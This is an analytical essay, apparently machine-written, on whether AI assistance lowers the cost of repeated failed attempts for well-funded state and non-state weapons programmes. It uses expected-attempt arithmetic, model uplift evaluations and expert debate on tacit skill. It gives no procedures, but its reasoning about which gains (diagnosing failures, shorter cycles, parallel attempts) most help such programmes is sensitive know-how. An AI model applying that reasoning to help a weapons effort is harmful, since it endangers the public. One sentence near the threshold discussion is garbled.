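# How AI assistance changes the cost of repeated trial and error for well-funded groups seeking weapons

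## Weapons programmes as a series of attempts

A weapons programme is an organised effort to develop, produce and be able to use a weapon. States run most of them, and a few private groups have run their own. Programmes seldom work the first time. When something fails, the people involved make a change and try again. Here, an *attempt* is one try at a step of a programme, or at the whole of it, that ends in success or failure. An *iteration* is an attempt followed by a change based on what people learned from it.

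Much of the public argument about AI and weapons concerns untrained individuals who could not start without help. A well-funded group can already start and can afford to fail, so AI might instead change how often it fails, how much each failure costs and how long it waits before trying again.

### One iteration and its four costs

An iteration has five stages: design, purchase, building, testing and diagnosis. In design, the group decides what to make and how, on paper or in software. It then buys materials, equipment and outside services, and uses them to build a physical product or, in a cyber programme, working code. Testing shows whether the result works as designed. *Diagnosis* means finding out which step failed and why. This is hard because a failed test shows only that something went wrong. The fault may lie in the design, a bad batch of material, poor execution or the test itself,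 and a group that guesses wrong changes the wrong thing and spends money on another failed attempt.

Each iteration takes money, time and the attention of scarce staff. It also creates *exposure*, the chance that an attempt, purchase or test alerts the authorities to the group. The usual measure of time is *cycle time*, the period from the start of one attempt until the group is ready for the next.

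A rich group can reduce delay somewhat by running several attempts at once, and it can hire some staff. But spending more tends to increase the risk of exposure, because a larger programme places more orders, employs more people who may talk and runs more tests that somebody may notice. The stages of the work also have different demands. Design and diagnosis mostly require expert attention, purchasing requires money and risks exposure, and testing takes time and also risks exposure. A tool that halves design time will therefore barely shorten the cycle if the group spends most of it waiting for deliveries or test results.

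### Who can afford to repeat what

A *novice*, a person with little or no practical training in the relevant field, can read, plan and ask questions repeatedly at no cost. Physical attempts are harder to repeat because savings run out, every purchase adds to the risk of detection, and somebody who has never seen a procedure go right has trouble telling what went wrong. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a magazine survey of the field, uses the average American mass shooter as its example, a man who acts alone without particular expertise or resources.

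A funded non-state group can rent premises, replace broken equipment and pay its people through months of failure. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, according to Transformer. Such a group has more trouble finding staff than money. It has to recruit in secret, mostly among people who share its aims, and it has no lawful place to test.

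An expert-backed team may have less money than a cult and still need fewer attempts, because its members do the routine steps correctly and can diagnose a failure. Its scarce resource is the working hours of a few people. Such teams are also hard to assemble, for largely non-technical reasons. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

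A state programme can repeat almost anything for decades, with legal cover at home, but it cannot freely repeat tests that use up scarce material. Foreign intelligence services or inspectors may also discover the programme, which could lead to sanctions.

The term *well-funded actor* covers state programmes and any non-state group that can pay for staff, facilities and repeated failure, whether or not it has its own experts. In practice these types overlap. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that the users included state-backed research groups.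 That headline goes further than Anthropic's statement, since research that could support a weapon is not yet an attempt to build one. The episode is still good evidence that the users who worry a developer include trained people with institutional backing.

The resources an attempt consumes also vary greatly with the weapon. Nuclear programmes are short of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that takes years of industrial work to produce, so a state with enough for a handful of devices cannot lightly use one to test its design. Chemical and biological attempts require practice more than rare material, because the same written procedure can give different results for different people, and living things behave especially unpredictably. A missile programme loses an expensive missile with every flight test, often in view of other countries' satellites and radars. A small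 drone costs so little that a group can crash dozens, provided it has somewhere to fly them. In cyber operations, an attempt against a private copy of some software uses computing time and need not alert anybody, so a team can fail thousands of times before it touches a real system. Evidence that AI makes repeated failure nearly free in cyber work therefore applies poorly to programmes whose attempts consume plutonium, rockets or months of skilled labour.

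### What "AI assistance" covers

Most people who talk about AI mean chat models, which are large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer questions in ordinary language. A weapons programme can use them to pull together scattered literature and suggest why a procedure might have failed. Early sceptics replied that a search engine offers the same facts, but Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that he sees a stark difference between getting an answer already synthesised and searching for the pieces, probably without success. A chat model cannot run experiments, so it adds no new empirical knowledge of its own.

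Agents are the same kind of model, but they can act. They run software, write code, look things up and work through many steps without a person prompting each one.

Biological design tools are specialised models that predict the structure of proteins, propose new ones or estimate what a mutation will do. They are the clearest example of computation replacing a costly physical attempt. Before 2020, according to Transformer, working out the structure of one protein took months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction tool, has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. But a predicted structure is only one input to a design and is far from a working product, and users need to know what to ask. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of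 the results.

The remaining kind is laboratory automation, in which software-controlled machines handle samples, run experiments and record measurements, sometimes with an AI model choosing what to try next. Unlike the other kinds, it helps with building and testing. It also favours groups with money, because they can buy or hire the equipment.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025, where participants distinguished AI tools by whom they help. Several held that general-purpose models lower barriers for a wider range of users. Others pointed to biological design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. This distinction may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer he expects researchers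 to send their questions to agents, which will run a set of narrow biological tools and explain the output in plain language. If he is right, a funded group without specialists will be able to use tools that today mostly benefit specialists. Roundtable participants also said that relevant capability often comes from several tools connected together, so a test of any single model can miss it.

### Uplift and the two thresholds

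*Uplift* is how much better a person or team does a task with AI than without it. The baseline is usually internet access alone. In the simplest study, researchers give two similar groups the same task, let one of them use a model, and compare the results. The gain may be a higher *success rate per attempt* (the probability that a single attempt works), less time, or a better plan on paper. These gains are not interchangeable, since a team that writes its plan in days instead of weeks may still fail in the laboratory as often as before.

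Measurement is weak even for simple cases. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable warned that clean estimates are hard to produce when results depend on equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. One participant said that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models built in 2022.

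Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB-1* concerns known weapons. According to the wording hugobowne reproduces in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB-2* concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions, describes it as the point where a model lets such a team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. Anthropic revised CB-2 during 2026.

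Neither definition quite fits a well-funded group that keeps trying to make a known weapon. CB-1 covers known weapons but is about less experienced people, while CB-2 covers well-funded groups but is about new weapons. Models past CB-1 probably still help such a group. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, likely crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time.

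Anthropic's published assessment of how much its models could help well-resourced teams changed quickly during 2026. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors in producing novel weapons. It rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty". In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, but conceded that this judgement was much less clear than the one on CB-1. A model could therefore help a funded team substantially without crossing the threshold, for example by taking weeks off every iteration without replacing the team's experts.

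In September Anthropic treated both Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Its most recent determination was for Claude Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November 2026. Anthropic again decided that the model did not trigger CB-2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes at length from the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

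In one exercise, expert teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. These estimates and self-reports concern written plans. They suggest that the model saves a lot of time in designing each attempt, but they don't show whether the attempts would fail less often, and quick plans of low feasibility might even lead to more and earlier failures.

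thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. MCNAIR, writing about Mythos 5.1, objects to the dependence on evaluations that need a great deal of human labour, and says the newest automated CB-2 test it knows of dates from May 2026. Both complaints seem fair to me-less readers of the public record: a threshold without a stated trigger is hard for outsiders to check.

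### The dispute over failed attempts

Some analysts expect AI to eliminate failed attempts, because better design and advice would catch mistakes before anyone builds anything. Others expect about as many failures as before, but think each will be cheaper and shorter. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable had roughly this in mind when they suggested that AI could shorten iteration cycles. A third view, also raised at that roundtable, is that the main cost comes from hands-on skill and variable experiments, and that AI leaves this cost largely unchanged.

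## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

These three views are about different terms in one short sum. Suppose a group makes attempts one after another, and each works with the same probability *p* whatever happened before. The group always makes at least one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* that attempt fails and the group is back where it started, so the expected number of attempts E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − *p*)E, which gives

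E = 1/*p*

A success rate of 50% therefore means two attempts on average, and a rate of 10% means ten. Every attempt has a price *c* for materials, equipment and outside services. It also takes one cycle time *t*, during which the group pays running costs of *r* a month for salaries and premises. The expected total is then

total cost = (1/*p*) × (*c* + *r* × *t*)

Analysts who expect AI to eliminate failures are predicting a higher *p*. Those who expect as many failures, but cheaper and shorter ones, are predicting a lower *c* and *t*. Those who think hands-on skill is the main obstacle expect *p* to stay roughly the same.

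At a success rate of 10%, a group needs ten attempts on average to succeed. But the chance that ten attempts in a row all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so a group that budgets for the average has about one chance in three of ending with nothing. To have a 95% chance of success, it would have to be able to pay for 29 attempts. Much of the advantage of having more money is being able to continue through a long run of failures, though the authorities may stop the group first.

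### Seven steps at 50% each

Most arguments about AI and weapons involve a chain of steps. Abi Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* uses a chain of seven, each with a 50% chance of working, so the chance that all seven work is 0.8%. She concludes that an unskilled actor will find it nearly impossible to complete the chain "unless they have very substantial resources", and that the odds stay extremely low even if a language model helps with some of the steps. This is roughly right for a single attempt. If AI made three of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would still be only about 6%.

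The caveat about resources matters a great deal, because 0.8% is the chance of success for a group that goes through the chain once without repeating any step. A group that can check each step when it finishes and repeat it if it failed needs two tries per step on average, or 14 *step-attempts* (single tries at single steps) for the whole chain. A group that learns of a failure only at the end, and cannot tell which step caused it, has to repeat the whole chain and needs an average of 128 full runs, or 896 step-attempts.

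In an intermediate case, a group notices each failure at once but still has to return to the first step, for example because the work so far has spoiled. It should expect 254 step-attempts. Noticing failures at once therefore reduces the expected total from 896 to 254, and keeping the finished steps reduces it further to 14.

Suppose AI then raises the success rate of every step from 50% to 60%.

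| | 50% per step | 60% per step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single pass succeeds | 0.8% | 2.8% | 3.6 times higher |
| Expected step-attempts if the group can check and repeat each step | 14 | 11.7 | 17% fewer |
| Expected step-attempts if every failure sends the group back to the start | 254 | 87 | 66% fewer |
| Expected step-attempts if failure shows only at the end | 896 | 250 | 72% fewer |

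The same help from AI more than triples one actor's chances and saves another a sixth of its work. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will misjudge what AI does for the other actor. Published estimates often concern people who get one try. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, for instance, Righetti (2025) multiplies stage probabilities for lone attackers, and none of the six parameters is the number of attempts. Omitting it is defensible for lone attackers, and Righetti notes that misuse by states needs a separate analysis, but the results cannot simply be applied to funded groups.

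The 17% is also an average, and it understates the gain for a group that is about to run out of money. The better funded a group is, the less it gains from a higher success rate. If the group that checks its steps can afford exactly 14 step-attempts, its chance of finishing the chain is about 60% without AI and 85% with it. If it can afford 20, its chance is 94% without AI, and AI adds only about five points.

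### Why diagnosis can matter more than a better success rate

In the table, the group that gets AI help but sees failures only at the end still needs 250 step-attempts, while the group that can check its steps needs 14 without AI. To need only 14 without checking its steps, a group would have to raise the success rate of every step from 50% to about 91%.

Checks are rarely perfect. Suppose they catch half of the failed steps, and the rest show up only in the final test, after which the group starts again. At a 50% success rate per step, the expected total is about 160 step-attempts. Raising the success rate to 60% lowers the total to about 66, while keeping it at 50% but catching 90% of failures lowers the total to about 25. On these numbers, an AI model that helped a team recognise bad results would save more step-attempts than one that helped it avoid them, if AI models can do this for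 physical work. Olvera points out that testing also brings risk and delay, and that a team that skips it may discover a failure three steps later.

Knowing why a step failed helps a group more than only knowing that it failed. Suppose a group starts each step with a 50% chance of success and learns enough from each failure to add ten percentage points to its next try. It then needs about 1.8 tries per step, instead of the two it would need without learning, or 12.4 tries for the whole chain. That is close to the 11.7 it would need if AI had raised its chance to 60% from the start and it learned nothing from its failures.

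The cost formula also shows how saving time saves money. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt at a step costs 1 unit and takes one month, and that the group's running costs are 2 units a month. The group that checks its steps then expects to spend 42 units over 14 months. Raising the success rate to 60% reduces this to 35 units and just under 12 months. Halving the price of each attempt also reduces the total to 35 units, but it saves no time. Halving the cycle time reduces the total to 28 units and the duration to seven months. The success rate would have to reach 75% to save as much money. A group that spends most of its budget on its own people therefore has good reason to want shorter cycles.

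### When one step is much harder than the rest

Real steps differ in difficulty, and so do the people attempting them. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) describe a biological attack as a chain in which every step must succeed and more powerful actors do better at each step. They find that if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. This is because the chances of success at each step multiply. An actor with a 90% chance at each step is 1.8 times as likely as one with a 50% chance to complete a single step, but about 61 times as likely to complete seven in a row. With fewer necessary steps, this advantage shrinks and the larger number of weak actors matters more. A tool that removed steps would therefore raise weak actors' chances proportionally more than strong actors'.

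*Who Should We Fear More* also shows that when steps are unequal, the hardest one mostly limits an actor, even one that can retry. If six steps each have a 90% chance of success and a seventh has a 5% chance, a group that checks each step and repeats failures expects to make about 27 attempts, 20 of them on the hard step. AI that made all six easy steps certain would save the group less than one attempt, whereas raising the hard step's chance from 5% to 10% would save ten. An average improvement across many tasks is thus a poor guide to what a well-funded group would save, because its money already gets it past the easy ones.

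### When the approach cannot work

This arithmetic assumes that a group that keeps trying will eventually succeed. But some approaches are unsound and will fail however often they are repeated. If the group's approach might be one of these, the expected number of attempts is no longer 1/*p*, because the group may never succeed.

Say a group gives even odds that its approach is sound. If it is, each attempt works with probability 0.3, and if it isn't, every attempt fails. After *n* failures in a row, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

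probability that the approach is sound = 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and each attempt has a 30% chance of success if it is. One failure lowers the probability that the approach is workable to 41%, three lower it to 26%, and five lower it to about 14%. The chance that the next attempt succeeds therefore falls from 15% at the start to about 4% after five failures, while an untried approach with the same initial odds would still offer 15%. If the group continues with the original approach after five failures, there is an 86% chance that everything it spends from then on is wasted. A rich group can continue like this for much longer than a poor one.

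AI could make failure more informative by improving a group's execution. If a sound approach works half the time instead of 30% of the time, three failures are enough to bring the probability of soundness down to 11%, and the group can give up earlier. If a clumsy team has only a 10% success rate on sound approaches, five failures still leave the probability at 37%, so the team can't tell whether the idea or its own work is at fault. AI might also change the odds that the group starts with a sound approach. A model that judges feasibility well would steer the group away from hopeless approaches, while one that produces convincing plans for things that cannot work would steer it towards them. The low feasibility scores in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggest that the second outcome is a real possibility, at least for novel designs.

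An industry can get much better at individual steps without making each success cheaper. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) report that the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge scientific and technological gains. Drugs also failed in clinical development more often than in the 1970s. The comparison with weapons development is loose, because drug companies must satisfy regulators and compete with existing medicines. Still, it is a reason not to assume that faster and cheaper work at each stage will lower the cost of a success.

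### Attempts in parallel

Making several attempts at once usually saves time and costs more, but not always.

Richard Nelson (1959) studied the question in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for RAND, a research organisation advising the US Air Force. He concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reworks Nelson's 1961 example of developing a fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

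With one prototype, the project is expected to cost $90 million and take 58 months. With two in parallel, it is expected to cost $88 million and take 50.8 months. The second prototype saves time and a little money because it makes ending up with the expensive poor design less likely. Beyond two, extra parallel prototypes save time but raise the cost. Scherer adds a case Nelson did not consider, in which prototypes are built one after another until one is good. He finds that building up to three this way would cost $80.4 million and take 65.7 months, making it the cheapest option here but also the slowest.

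The seven-step chain gives a similar result. If the group makes two tries at each step simultaneously, it needs about 9.3 months instead of 14, but 18.7 step-attempts instead of 14. With the invented prices above, the total cost rises from 42 units to 56 if running two tries at once doubles the running costs, but falls to about 37 if the same people can handle both. This suggests that AI could also help a funded group by letting a small expert team supervise more attempts at the same time. A test of whether any single attempt goes better would not measure that benefit.

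Learning, however, favors making attempts one after another. Scherer notes that this case gets stronger when each failure improves the odds of the next try, since simultaneous attempts cannot benefit from one another's results. Teams working in parallel can still benefit if they share what they learn as they go, which strengthens the case for parallel work. A mixture of the two approaches often does best. In Scherer's calculations, spreading the trials over two periods was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, even with no learning, but going from two periods to three or four added little.

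Parallel attempts also protect against an unsound approach, but only if they use different approaches. With the odds used earlier, five simultaneous attempts at one approach have a 42% chance of producing at least one success, because they all fail if the approach is unsound. One attempt at each of five unrelated approaches has a 56% chance. American officials hedged this way during the Second World War. According to Scherer, they initially backed five methods of producing fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and the ranking of the methods by perceived promise changed several times. Few organisations other than states can afford to hedge on that scale.

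### Where the arithmetic is unrealistic

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, that *p* stays constant and that every step either works or fails. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some of the best recent data on how they fail come from AI agents, which researchers can run thousands of times. These agents do software tasks, so the data don't measure success rates in a laboratory or on a test range.

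Failures tend to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the multiplication of step probabilities "only a baseline", because an agent may recover from an error and because errors may depend on each other. It cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The paper also describes a small model in which the agent detects and repairs some errors, and the rest eventually cause the task to fail. In this model, success over a long run depends mainly on the rate of recovery. This agrees with the seven-step example, where the ability to catch failures made the largest difference.

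Later retries also succeed less often than a constant *p* would imply. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents recovered from 84.4% of failures within three further checks on the shorter workloads. If every retry had the same chance of working, this would have risen to nearly 99% within seven checks, but it reached only 87.9%. On much longer workloads, the rate rose from 69.6% within three checks to only 73.0% within seven. Presumably some failures were easy to fix and others were close to impossible for these agents.

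Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret this kind of pattern. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, so that doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. By 2026 he had concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the data cannot settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task stayed constant. For example, the unsound approach above has a fixed success rate of either 0.3 or zero, but an observer who doesn't know which will lower their estimate of the chance of success after every failure. A weapons programme's long record of failure could therefore mean that the team is not improving or that the task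 was impossible all along.

People can also improve, some more than others. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) compared two groups who had failed repeatedly and found that their performance had already diverged between the first failure and the second. If that carries over to weapons programmes, a single value of *p* will underestimate a team that learns and overestimate one that only repeats itself.

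*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) observes that some preparatory steps in a cyberattack arguably cannot fail. An attacker always ends up with something, but its quality varies and affects the chances that later steps succeed. If AI improves the preparation, the formula has to count the gain as a higher success rate in those later steps. A study that only records whether people complete each step could miss that gain entirely.

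## The case that AI changes little for funded groups

Analysts who expect AI to do little for funded groups usually rely on one of two arguments. One is that success depends on skill and organisation, which a group builds slowly through its own failures and can't get from money or a chat model. The other is that a funded group can already hire experts and pay for repeated failure, so AI adds little. These arguments rest on opposite assumptions about whether a group can buy the skill it needs.

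### Skill that comes only with practice

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, is a leading proponent of the practice argument. She and a colleague interviewed former members of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, from technicians to administrators. She says in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, that this work convinced her that knowledge is the main barrier to such weapons. She thinks policymakers focus too much on materials and equipment because they borrow their framework from nuclear weapons.

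She argues first that living organisms respond to small differences in handling and surroundings, some of which nobody can measure. A team may repeat a procedure exactly, as far as it can tell, and fail many times before it succeeds, without knowing why. Skill with one organism is also of little use with another, so a group that changes organism after a run of failures has to relearn much of the work. In the earlier example, an untried approach was a better choice than one that had failed five times, but that calculation left out the time needed to relearn.

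People acquire this skill mostly from one another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sorts tacit knowledge by who holds it. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some is spread across the members of a team, and it tends to disappear when the team splits up. Some lies in an organisation's work habits. Written instructions leave most of this out, and they describe work done in a different laboratory. One Soviet plant took five years to produce a weapon even though it already had extensive protocols and samples for it.

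The same problem occurs in ordinary science. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a researcher from Belgium who spent roughly a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique. He mastered it there but could not reproduce it after he returned home.

People also keep trying for longer when they have seen somebody else succeed. During the Cold War, she says, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire for lasers that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and obtained the same measurements in front of his hosts, who matched them after about a year of practice. In the earlier example, five failures cut a group's confidence in its approach from 50% to 14%. If a demonstration had made the group 99% sure at the start, it would still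 be 94% sure after the same five failures. A chat model cannot provide such a demonstration, only the claim that an approach works.

Secret programmes are bad at spreading skill. To avoid detection, managers divide up the work and limit what each person knows, so somebody who is stuck may never learn that a colleague elsewhere has the answer. Managers also prefer loyal people to competent ones, and the people they choose may add secrecy to hide their failures. Spending more does not fix these problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that when Libya and Iraq obtained centrifuge technology for enriching uranium, it stayed in its delivery crates because nobody there knew how to use it.

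Learning from failure could matter more than good advice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team starts with a 5% chance of success per attempt and adds five percentage points with every failure. It needs about 5.3 attempts on average. If AI doubled its starting chance to 10%, it would need 4.5. A team that also started at 5% but learned nothing would need 20. On these figures, an organisation that prevents learning adds far more attempts than the better start saves.

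Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that users without experience cannot tell whether a model's advice is right, and that experts, who often can, still have to check it in the laboratory. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose and address problems. But each suggested explanation for a failure is a guess until somebody tests it, so a model might help a team decide which guesses to test first, but the team would still have to test them. New tools also bring new faults. She describes scientists who ask colleagues online how to fix a problem with a laboratory kit, copy the answer and find that it does not work for them.

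### What practitioners say

Abi Olvera's 2026 interviews with biosecurity professionals, many with decades of laboratory experience, support much of this account. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn biology through apprenticeship, and that it resembles plumbing or surgery more than other sciences. They improve by failing repeatedly beside someone with years of experience. Students sometimes need more than 50 tries to learn to transfer small amounts of liquid properly. Someone working alone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why the work had failed, or might never find out.

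But her interviewees disagree about how rare the necessary skill is. Olvera's companion essay, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, gives two experts' rough estimates of how many people in American academia could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. Much of this roughly hundredfold gap comes from different views of how hard one part of the work is. If practitioners differ this much about the barrier, nobody can say with confidence how much of it AI removes.

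Olvera also reports that AI makes some steps easier and cheaper and improves planning. But it does the same for bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so she thinks it does not yet significantly change the calculation for somebody who wants to cause harm. This is reassuring about which weapon people will choose, but less so about a group already committed to a biological programme, because AI could save that group many attempts even if bombs remained the better option for everybody else.

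The rarity of biological attacks supports the practice argument less than it seems to. Olvera's practitioners say that such weapons are hard to make, but also that they are bad weapons, since nobody can aim or time them reliably. Either problem alone would make attacks rare. According to Enikos, a Greek news site reporting on a New York Times analysis, Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too difficult.

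### Can a model put practice into words?

The main objection to the practice argument, which Inglesby makes in the same article, is that a chat model differs from a document because a user can keep asking it questions, including about what went wrong. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, likewise writes that language models and open biological tools can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". It expects this to help inexperienced people in particular.

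The historical evidence concerns written protocols, which could not answer questions from staff at the Soviet plant. Part of the help the designers gave when they came in person was presumably answering such questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side and talk, but she denies that they can do this with all of it. She says that a model's instructions, even if they contain no errors, do not give anybody laboratory skills.

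The disagreement is about how much of an experienced colleague's contribution is talk and how much is manual and visual skill. The larger the share that is talk, the more a model could replace. The available evidence does not give a figure for that share. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she had tried to work out how long people take to lose such expertise, and that it depends on the environment. A reader who works with DNA commented under Olvera's essay that it slightly exaggerates the skill involved, because most of the work requires only basic coordination and knowledge of the instruments. The comment is anonymous and concerns only routine tasks, but written advice would help most with those tasks.

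Results from beginners do not establish how much AI would help funded groups. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a trial in which AI gave 153 novices no significant help in the laboratory, but novices are also the people least able to recognise bad advice. A trained team that is weak in one area can judge much of what a model tells it. If such a team learned nothing from its failures, and a model could help it raise its chance of success by five percentage points after each one, the expected number of attempts would fall from 20 to 5.3. The practice argument assumes that models cannot do this, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concession about experts makes that assumption less certain.

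The podcast's host wondered how much past failure came from secrecy, which every covert programme has to accept, and how much from the incompetence of the particular managers. A future group might be better run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself pushes competent people out, because leaders promote those they trust. That seems right as a tendency, though a group with a few scientists who are both loyal and able would avoid much of this problem.

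### Money already buys what AI offers

The argument from money is that a funded group can buy the help AI provides. A chat model gathers literature, suggests explanations for failures and drafts plans for a trained team. Scientists already do all of this, and a funded group can hire them and pay for the attempts that fail despite their advice. The group could therefore do anything it does with AI by using more staff or more time instead, so AI saves it only wages.

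The host of Hear This Idea reasons that if ten people can already make a weapon by themselves, a tool that is useful to those ten matters little. The tool matters for people who could succeed only with its help.

Some specialists think AI added little in recent cases. After Anthropic described the suspected biological misuse it had blocked, the virologist Marc Eloit, now retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen no example of anything people could not have done without AI. Wain-Hobson quotes this remark in *Anthropic Park 2*, along with Eloit's warning that AI brings the same protocols within reach of more people and could well help find entirely new ways to make pathogens more dangerous. Eloit's doubts about what AI adds therefore apply to capable users who follow known methods.

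Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks models such as Claude have had a relatively limited net effect on today's biosecurity risk, according to Enikos's account of a September 2026 New York Times analysis. This is compatible with the argument that AI changes little for funded groups, but Endy was assessing current chatbots in general and did not base his view on what rich groups can afford. He also thinks this may change as developers improve models made specifically for biological research.

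The cost formula illustrates the money argument. In the earlier example, if AI halves the running costs of the group that checks each of its seven steps, that group's expected spending falls from 42 units to 28, but it still needs 14 months and fails as often as before.

### When saved wages decide the outcome

But a group can spend what it saves on more attempts. Suppose the same group has 30 units in all. Without AI, it can afford ten step-attempts, and its chance of finishing all seven steps is about 17%. If AI halves its running costs, it can afford 15, and its chance rises to about 70%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A group with 60 units would go from 94% to 99.9%, which hardly matters. So the money argument holds only for groups that have much more money than they need.

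Wages are also a poor measure of what AI saves when a group is limited by the hours of a few specialists and cannot hire more. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggests that a model can free a good deal of these specialists' time, but the plans scored low on feasibility, so the time saved does not yet lead to a better programme.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several chat models for purposes including weapons engineering. This use alone does not show that any weapon worked better. It suggests that the group lacked some expertise it wanted, though people also ask chatbots things they could find out in other ways.

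Some officials think states have something to gain from AI. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, says that Russia, China and North Korea are developing prohibited biological weapons. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he calls it imperative to deny their researchers access to the most capable models. Denying access would make little sense if states could buy the same help, but his statement is a judgement about precaution, not evidence that any programme has benefited. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility that people who already have the expertise might cause destruction on a larger scale than before. In that case, AI could change what a programme produces even if the programme would have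 succeeded anyway.

### Which groups each argument fits

The two arguments cannot both apply in full to the same group. If skill comes only from years of shared practice, having money does not mean a group already has it, and a tool that supplied even part of it would be valuable. If money does buy skill, it is hard to explain why rich programmes have failed.

The case that AI changes little is probably strongest if money and AI both supply information and advice while practical skill remains scarce. AI would then duplicate what a funded group had already bought, and the group would still lack the skill it needed. But this version doesn't support the claim that such a group would succeed anyway. It also assumes that the group can find advisers as good as the model and as readily available, which is doubtful for a group that recruits in secret.

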